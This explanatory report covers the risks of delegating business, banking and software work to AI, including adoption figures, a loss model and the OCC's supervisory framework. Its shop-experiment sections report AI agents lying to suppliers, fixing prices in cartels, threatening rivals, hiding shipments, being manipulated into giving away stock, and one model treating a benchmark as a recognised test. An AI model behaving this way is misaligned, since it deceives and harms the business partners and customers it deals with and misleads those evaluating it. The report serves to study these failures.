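# The risks of delegating business decisions, essential services and software to AI

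## What is being handed to AI, and how far

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person used to, with or without a person's approval. Banks' computers have declined card payments for decades, but they did so under rules that a programmer wrote and an auditor could read. An AI model has no such list of rules. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text and other data, and it can then answer requests that nobody foresaw. This makes it suitable for work that was hard to automate before, such as settling a complaint or repairing a program, but it also makes its errors hard to predict by inspecting the model.

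Much of the newest delegation goes to agents. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or send payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent checks the result of each step and uses it to choose the next, until it reaches the goal or a limit its operator set. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), similarly defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Both definitions describe what an agent is able to do, and the organisation that runs it decides separately how much it may do without asking.

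### Four degrees of delegation

Take an imaginary online shop that receives 400 refund requests a day and refunds anything a customer sends back within 30 days of delivery.

At the lowest level of delegation, the AI only advises. It reads the customer's message and the order record and recommends a refund or a refusal, and a clerk decides and sends any money herself. If the shop lets the AI act after approval, the AI prepares the payment and the clerk presses a button to release it. She now starts from a finished decision, and refusing it takes more effort than accepting it. The shop can also let the AI act while a person watches. The AI then pays refunds as requests come in, and a supervisor follows the payments on a screen and can halt them, but she checks each one after the money has left. Finally, the AI can act alone. Nobody looks at individual refunds, and the shop learns of problems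 from its monthly accounts.

Now suppose the agent misreads the delivery date on 2% of requests and so wrongly favours eight refunds a day. A clerk who checks the dates stops all eight, whether the AI advises or waits for approval. A supervisor who opens 20 of the day's 400 payments at random has about a one in three chance of seeing a wrong one, so the error lasts about three days on average and the shop makes about 24 wrong payments. If the shop waits for the monthly accounts, it makes about 240, since customers who receive money they are not owed seldom complain. The agent is equally accurate in every case, but the losses grow the longer the error continues.

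A public benefits office, whose claimants may rely on it to pay their rent, could adopt any of these arrangements. Benefits are an essential service, one whose loss quickly harms the public. Other examples are payments, power, water, health care and air traffic control. An essential service needs a fallback, which is a manual or simpler way to deliver it when the automated one stops. For the benefits office, that might be clerks who still know how to pay a claim by hand.

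### How a change to software reaches its users

The shop's agent, the payment network and the warehouse behind it all run on software. Software changes constantly, and a change normally passes through six stages: writing, review, testing, merging, release and monitoring.

A programmer writes a change to meet a specification, which states what the program must do. She submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the team's shared code. Someone or something other than the author then checks it in a code review. Automated tests run the program on prepared cases and compare the results with the expected ones. If the change passes, the team merges it and later releases it to production, the live systems that users depend on. A careful team makes a staged release, giving the change to a small share of users or machines first and to more only if nothing breaks. The team then monitors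 error rates and complaints. If something goes wrong, it can do a rollback, which returns the system to the previous version.

Some defects get through every stage. A latent fault is a defect already in production that does no harm until particular conditions arise. For example, refund code might miscount a 30-day refund period only when it includes 29 February.

Coding agents now handle much of this process. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an agent that takes a plain-language description of a feature, writes the code, writes and runs tests, finds and fixes its own bugs, and prepares the pull request.

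Four terms distinguish how much of the work on code is handed to AI. AI-assisted code is written by a person with suggestions from a model. AI-written code is written by a model, whoever reviews or releases it. AI-reviewed code is checked by a model, alongside a person or in place of one. AI-shipped code reaches users without a person having read or approved that change. The categories overlap because they concern different stages, so a model can review a program that a person wrote. AI-shipped code corresponds to the refund agent that pays without asking, and whether anyone is watching then depends on the monitoring. A change that an engineer approves without opening does not count as AI-shipped, even though nobody has read it.

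### Shapiro's levels

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a six-level scale for AI-assisted programming, numbered zero to five and modelled on the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety regulator issued in 2013. He wrote in *The Five Levels* that he had seen dozens of companies move up through the same levels. The table follows a summary by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *The Five Levels*. The level 4 entry adds a detail from *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, by another developer, James Phoenix, in which the person writes specifications, leaves for 12 hours and comes back to see whether the tests pass.

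| Level | Shapiro's image | What the person does | Does a person read the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program, taking snippets from a model | Yes |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and boilerplate | Yes, all of it |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs in tandem with the model | Yes, every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews full time while AI generates most of the code | Yes |
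| 4 | Engineering team | Writes specifications and plans, checks test results | Not as a rule |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that builds and tests the software | No |

For the risk of failure, the important change comes between levels 3 and 4, when the person stops reading the code and judges the program by its test results. The levels before that differ mainly in how much the person types. Level 5 is a software factory, in which agents write, test and approve code from specifications and no person reads it. Shapiro knew only a handful of people working this way, in teams of fewer than five. One such team, at the security-software company StrongDM, has since made its way of working public. Willison (2026) reported in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code.

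Shapiro based his scale on what he saw at the companies he met, and he doesn't say how many are at each level. A company can also be at several levels at once. Phoenix treats the level as a property of the repository, which holds one project's code. On that view, a shop might run its holiday-rota tool at level 5 and keep its payment code at level 2.

### How far companies have gone

Google has published the best-known figures on how much new code AI writes. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75%. His post for a company conference, *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026), also describes customers who used to ask whether they could build an agent and now ask how to manage thousands of them.

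By October 2026 Pichai had given up on the measure. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes him calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's staff touch. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* relays two numbers he preferred: in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI system, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third. These numbers are a better kind of evidence because they measure results. But Google reported them about its own product, they don't separate Argon's effect from other causes, and many latent faults take longer than four weeks to appear.

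Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone further in delegating coding to AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Its examples of useful work are better evidence. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

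These numbers come from companies that sell the tools, and outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. The safety organisation Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that this was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was nearer 50%. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%.

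The shares are lower elsewhere, though most of the figures are older. Fortune cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and a study in the journal *Science* that attributed about 29% of US-written Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub to AI. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools, respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, a figure that combines AI-written and AI-assisted code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that no one has measured the share across the industry.

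The broadest source on agents outside programming is McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. Use is still uneven within firms. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaled agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

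Only 37% of respondents credited AI of any kind with some positive effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. It may matter more for reliability that 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Respondents in technology and health care reported this most often, followed by those in professional services and in energy and materials. A hospital group that builds its own scheduling program also takes over the testing and monitoring that a supplier used to do.

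### What the shares leave out

None of these figures shows how much code reaches users unread, because they measure only the first of the six stages, and any human review comes at the second. Let *w* be the share of new code that AI writes, and *u* the fraction of that code which no person reads or approves before release. The AI-shipped share is then *w* × *u*. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai's full sentence from April 2026, in which he describes the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". If that description is accurate, *u* is zero at Google, and so is the AI-shipped share. In a software factory, *w* and *u* are both one. A firm where AI writes 30% of the code and half of that is released unread has an AI-shipped share of 15%, which is higher than Google's even though AI writes a smaller share of its code.

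All the shares above are values of *w* or rough estimates of it, but *u* is the number that matters for safety. It is also hard to measure, because "approved" can mean anything from an hour's reading to a click. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. If people there also read every line, each engineer would have to read about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

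Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular public Python projects, up to November 2025, and identified 9,428 as the work of coding agents. The projects merged 77% of those and rejected the rest. They merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but 38% of those from Cognition's Devin. Agents' work was therefore still being filtered in these projects, at least at that date, but the merge counts don't show whether a person read the merged code. The researchers could recognise an agent's work only if it carried a trace, such as a telltale branch name or a line crediting Claude as co-author, so they counted any other AI-written code as human.

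The figures on business agents also don't distinguish agents that need human approval from those that act alone. McKinsey's survey counts an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to release the same as one that pays them on its own.

Adoption figures are therefore a poor measure of danger. Danger depends on how likely each kind of failure is, such as a wrong refund, a deleted database or a software fault missed in review, and on how far the failure can spread before somebody stops it. Delegating work to AI can make failures less likely but let them spread further. Fifty clerks who each misjudge 3% of claims will mostly misjudge different claims on different days. An agent that misjudges 1% is better on average, but if fifty offices run the same model, an unfamiliar form may cause errors in all of them on the same morning. This is a correlated failure, meaning that failures occur together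 more often than they would by chance because they share a cause.

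## Deciding which decisions to hand over

An organisation usually learns how well an AI system does a task by trying it out. Before handing the task over, the organisation also needs to know what happens when the system makes a mistake, which depends mostly on five things.

The consequence of an error is the harm done in a single case. A clumsy product description does a shop almost no harm, while a wrongly refused benefit claim can leave a family without a home. Reversibility is whether the organisation can undo the harm, and how much it would have to spend to do so. Reach is the number of cases that one error affects. A slip in a letter affects one customer, but a wrong rule in a pricing program affects every sale. Detection time is how long the error continues before somebody notices. Authority is what the system can do without asking, such as reading records, spending money or deleting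 files. It limits the possible harm, since an agent that cannot make payments, for example, cannot overpay anyone.

The loss from a fault can be calculated from four of these. If the fault affects *n* cases a day, lasts *d* days and costs *c* per case, and the organisation recovers a fraction *r* of the money, the loss is *n* × *d* × *c* × (1 − *r*). Take the online shop whose refund agent wrongly favours eight customers a day. If the mistake lasts 30 days, each wrong refund costs $50 and the shop recovers a quarter of the money, it loses $9,000. Suppose the shop also lets an agent set prices, and the agent sets every price $3 too low. If the shop makes 5,000 sales a day, takes two days to notice and recovers nothing, it loses $30,000. The pricing error loses more than three times as much as the refund error, even though it costs much less per case and ends sooner.

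| Task for the shop's AI | Cost of one wrong case | Can the shop undo it? | Cases affected | Noticed after | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies for a clerk to edit | Very little | Yes, before sending | One | Minutes | Drafts only |
| Pay refunds alone | $50 | Sometimes | 8 a day | Up to a month | Spends money |
| Set prices alone | $3 | Not once goods ship | 5,000 a day | Two days | Changes the whole catalogue |
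| Delete inactive accounts | A customer's order history | Only from a backup | Every account that fits the rule | Months | Destroys records |

The shop could hand over the drafting immediately. It should hand over the deletions last, however simple they are, and only after someone has successfully restored a backup.

Authority is the easiest of the five to change, and some large financial firms have limited it for AI agents. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup refused to let customers' agents log in to accounts, but they still let customers share data such as balances through approved read-only connections, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The broker Charles Schwab is developing connections on the same principle. The banks had a financial motive as well as a safety one, because agents that automatically moved household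 savings to better-paying accounts could cost banks $47 billion a year, on one estimate. Letting agents read accounts but not make payments still makes sense, because it prevents the most expensive errors and keeps much of the convenience.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, lets AI agents shop with a customer's payment card, but the customer approves each purchase. *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ENSafrica, reports that later versions could let agents buy without asking, within limits on spending, product type or time period.

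### The OCC's framework for banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for judging such choices on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, announced it as a tool for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" in everyday business. The federal government now uses that phrase for any artificial intelligence, whether or not it outthinks people. The framework covers activities including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). Before then, banks had little official guidance on the newest systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the OCC's April 2026 guidance on model risk left out generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

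The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The table takes the components from the OCC's list and their groupings from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
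|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
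| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep critical work going | Operational resilience |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; internal audit and independent challenge; third-party and vendor risk |

With a human in the loop, the AI acts after a person approves, and with a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches. These controls also count toward oversight, and cybersecurity also counts toward resilience.

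Everything else depends on the written purpose, because nobody can say that an agent has overstepped limits the bank never wrote down. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state those limits "in terms that can be tested". An action outside them may count as a control failure even when its result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank lets an agent answer account questions but not waive fees, waiving a fee may count as a failure even if the customer deserved the waiver.

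The ranking comes under the Risk pillar. The factors that Morrison Foerster lists include the consequence of the decision, reversibility, autonomy, the scope of the system's permissions, the sensitivity of the data and the system's links to other systems. Most of the five criteria above are there in some form. Detection time is missing, although the framework deals with detection under resilience. The omission seems a weakness, given how much the shop's losses depend on detection time. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC does recognise the danger of a system that keeps running while it takes inappropriate actions, which an alarm that sounds only when the system stops would miss.

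The OCC also gives four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, "critical", covers systems that act partly or wholly on their own and can seriously affect customers or money. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples for tier 1 include real-time credit decisions, and those for tier 2 include AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

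According to the OCC, as Mayer Brown and others report, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The sophistication of the technology therefore does not decide the tier. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) similarly warns that a coding assistant may deserve a high ranking if it can change production systems, even though a bank might classify it as an office productivity tool.

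Once things are sorted into tiers, people stop checking how those in the same tier differ. Before 2008, regulators and investors treated everything with the top credit rating, AAA, as low-risk, from ordinary corporate bonds to complex securities built on risky debt. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that grouping such different risks together contributed significantly to the financial crisis. Two payment agents in tier 1 can differ as widely if one has a daily limit of $10,000 and the other has none, so a bank should record the answers used to assign each agent's tier with its tier number.

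The framework guides examiners and creates no new requirement. The OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. According to Crowell & Moring, departing from it is not by itself grounds for formal criticism by an examiner. However, existing law still applies when a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, and examiners may ask the framework's questions during visits.

A ranking also goes out of date. Morrison Foerster's summary says banks should assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, which could be a new model from the supplier or a new permission. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough when updates or new instructions can alter a system's behaviour.

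### Putting a price on a rare failure

A lender's AI system might make a million decisions a year and get 0.5% of them wrong, at a cost of $40 per error. Those 5,000 errors would cost $200,000 a year. The system might also have a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that costs $500 million, perhaps because it starts approving a whole class of loans that it should refuse. The expected loss from such a failure would be $500,000 a year, two and a half times the cost of the everyday errors.

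The $500,000 is a yearly average that would never appear in a lender's accounts, because the big failure costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $500 million in the remaining year.

A short trial would measure the rate of everyday errors precisely but would almost certainly miss the large failure. Three months of operation would cover 250,000 decisions and turn up about 1,250 everyday errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. The chance of seeing the large failure in that time is about one in 4,000. Running the system for longer would hardly help, because the lender would need about 3,000 years without such a failure to be 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 0.1% (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05).

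The 0.1% will be a rough guess based on other evidence, such as near misses, deliberate attempts to break the system, or engineers' reasoning about how it could fail. At 0.01% the expected loss falls to $50,000, and at 1% it rises to $5 million, so the range of plausible losses might be too wide to base a decision on.

The size of the failure is easier to control than its probability. If the lender can reliably cap the loss at $5 million, the expected cost falls to $5,000 a year at the original probability, or $50,000 if the true probability is ten times higher. A cap matters even more to a lender with less than $500 million in reserve, because one uncapped failure would put it out of business, however low the expected annual cost. Customers or the public could also bear part of the loss, and the lender has less reason to count that part.

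### Comparing the system with the people who do the work now

People make mistakes too, so the lender has to compare the system with its present staff. Suppose the staff get 1.5% of decisions wrong, at the same $40 each, so their errors cost $600,000 a year. The AI's errors in a trial cost $200,000, which makes it look $400,000 cheaper. Including the rare failure raises its total to $700,000, which is $100,000 more than the staff's. But if the AI also saves $1 of staff time on each decision, the lender saves $1 million and is $900,000 better off overall by delegating. The staff may also have a rare disaster, such as a dishonest manager who approves loans to friends, and a fair comparison includes that too.

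Error rates don't measure the harm caused by slow decisions. An organisation that refuses to delegate until the system is perfect keeps all its current errors and delays until then. If a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and takes 20 days to decide each one, a system that decides in two days would spare each week's claimants a combined 18,000 days of waiting, and some of those claimants will be behind with the rent. In fraud detection, a late decision may be useless, since a thief can empty an account while the case sits in a queue. The OCC, as quoted by Mayer Brown, "supports the reasonable adoption" of AI, which it expects to help banks detect fraud and serve customers faster and more consistently.

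To make the comparison, the organisation has to measure its staff's error rate, which many organisations have never done. It can give staff and the system the same sample of cases, without either seeing the other's answers, and have an independent expert settle every disagreement and check a sample of the cases where they agree. Judging the system against past staff decisions would take less work, but would count the system as wrong whenever it avoided a mistake that staff had made.

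Even a careful comparison of average error rates can mislead, because people's errors are usually scattered and a single system's are correlated. Suppose that 50 clerks decide a million claims a year and each gets 1% wrong, independently of the others. The office will make about 10,000 wrong decisions a year, rarely over 200 more or fewer. Now suppose that a system replacing them makes no mistakes in 19 years out of 20, but in the twentieth a redesigned form causes it to misjudge a fifth of all claims and nobody notices until the year is over. It makes 200,000 wrong decisions that year, which averages out to 10,000 a year over the 20 years, the same 1% error rate as the clerks'. A trial in any ordinary year would find no errors, but the bad year could produce far more appeals than the staff could handle.

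Real clerks are not fully independent. They share training and manuals, and a badly written instruction can mislead all of them at once. Repeated errors are also easier to trace. Once one complaint exposes the fault, the office can search its records for every claim of the same kind, whereas scattered mistakes have to be found one by one. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests this sort of search after an AI "misfire": the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has finished putting things right. This advantage exists only if somebody notices the fault early and the office has kept the records.

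The office should therefore compare error rates for each kind of claim as well as overall, especially for unusual kinds that a small sample may contain only once or twice. It also has to change how it handles appeals. If one clerk wrongly refuses a claim, another may approve it on appeal, but a system that reviews its own decision is likely to repeat the mistake.

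## Testing an AI that runs a business

An organisation can compare an AI system with its staff only after watching the system do the work. The most detailed public records of this come from small shops run by AI models. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, set up the first in 2025. The shops handled little money, but the models had to deal with customers and suppliers and manage a budget for weeks, which few tests of AI require.

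### Project Vend

In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack and change prices. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

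Claudius lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods, but it set prices badly. When employees started ordering cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only noted the request. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

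Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning, it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain what caused this behaviour or how the agent recovered, so it could not tell whether the fault would return.

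For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent a web browser, customer records and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. The agent could now collect payment before ordering, but it still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely stopped, even as the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was simply requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

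Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and it was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which makes one a poor check on the other.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for deals. Those who kept trying still got results. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

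Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were not yet bored with testing it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. A trial with friendly or bored customers would not have revealed that the agent could be persuaded to do this.

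### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, in charge. Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders said they wanted to learn what agents can and cannot handle, not to build a chain of shops. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna managed hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

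Within two weeks Luna had made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In late April Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described the shop as "reportedly profitable". But by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

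Luna may not have caused all of that. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and a human manager might also have struggled to cover it by selling board games and soap dispensers. A fair test would compare Luna's shop with a similar one run by a human manager on the same budget, and Andon Labs has not reported such a test.

It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists orders, art deals and schedule changes that no human had approved in advance, but SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that he more or less ran the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist. He called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off, but he sometimes ignored its instructions to check the back room because that would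 have left the shop floor unattended. When staff work around bad instructions, the shop's results make the agent look better than it is.

In August Luna decided to fire an employee who, according to SFGate, had come in late, left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) argues that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Publicity and research can go together, but the company benefits when its agents do something newsworthy.

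Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent named Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. About a month later, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Much of the money went on one-time set-up costs, but Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It often messaged baristas outside working hours.

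Andon Labs suspects that the ordering errors came from the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A staff member told Landymore (2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*) that when the record of an old order drops out of the window, the agent no longer takes that order into account. A one-day trial would have ended before this happened.

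### Vending-Bench

A test in a real shop can't be rerun, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. It also pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

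The top score rose from about $8,000 in February 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6, to $15,515 in September, by GPT-6 Astra. The table shows some of the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the conduct that Andon Labs found. Some of that conduct occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

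| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
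| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; took part in no cartels |

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, but its average has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way. Astra had the best score, but it earned only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a smart strategy could make in the year, according to dvmblog (2026). The $63,000 is an estimate, not the result of a person playing the game.

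How the models made their money matters more here than how much they made. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower prices. In another run, it quoted a new supplier a discount that its current supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it.

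The models fixed prices just as deliberately. In a game in July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to nothing overnight, so it matched the price. Sol then complained to the game's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Across the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, Sol broke two, and a third model, Kimi K3, broke one. Opus 5 also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

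Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas its predecessor colluded in every Arena game. But GPT-6 Sol is the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers, and it earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that chose a model by its score alone could end up with one that breaks competition law on the company's behalf.

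There are good reasons not to read too much into these results. The instructions tell each model that only its bank balance counts, and in the Arena games the management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers considered the findings too anecdotal to compare the models' trustworthiness with confidence, and acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation. A person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

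Recognising the test can also lower a model's score. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Andon Labs found Claude Fable 5.2 recalling details of the paper that describes the test. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also missed wholesale prices because it placed only small orders, and it finished twelfth.

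### Paid remote work

Unlike a shopkeeper, who makes thousands of small decisions and can recover from most bad ones, a freelancer usually has to deliver one finished piece of work that a client will pay for. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents can do this. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

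When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Common failures included unfinished work, damaged files and results below professional quality. The agents tested were older than every model in the table above, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The method is still useful, because a client who has to redo a half-finished building plan has saved little, even if the plan is impressive for a machine.

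### Firms that took work back

Companies that hand over a whole function to AI rarely publish results in as much detail as Andon Labs does. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two, and scored as well as human agents on customer satisfaction. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

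All of those figures came from Klarna, and no outsider checked them. Even if they were accurate, quality could have suffered. If an assistant handles simple questions about payment dates well and disputed charges badly, the simple questions will dominate the average. Klarna would have needed separate results for each kind of request to see the difference.

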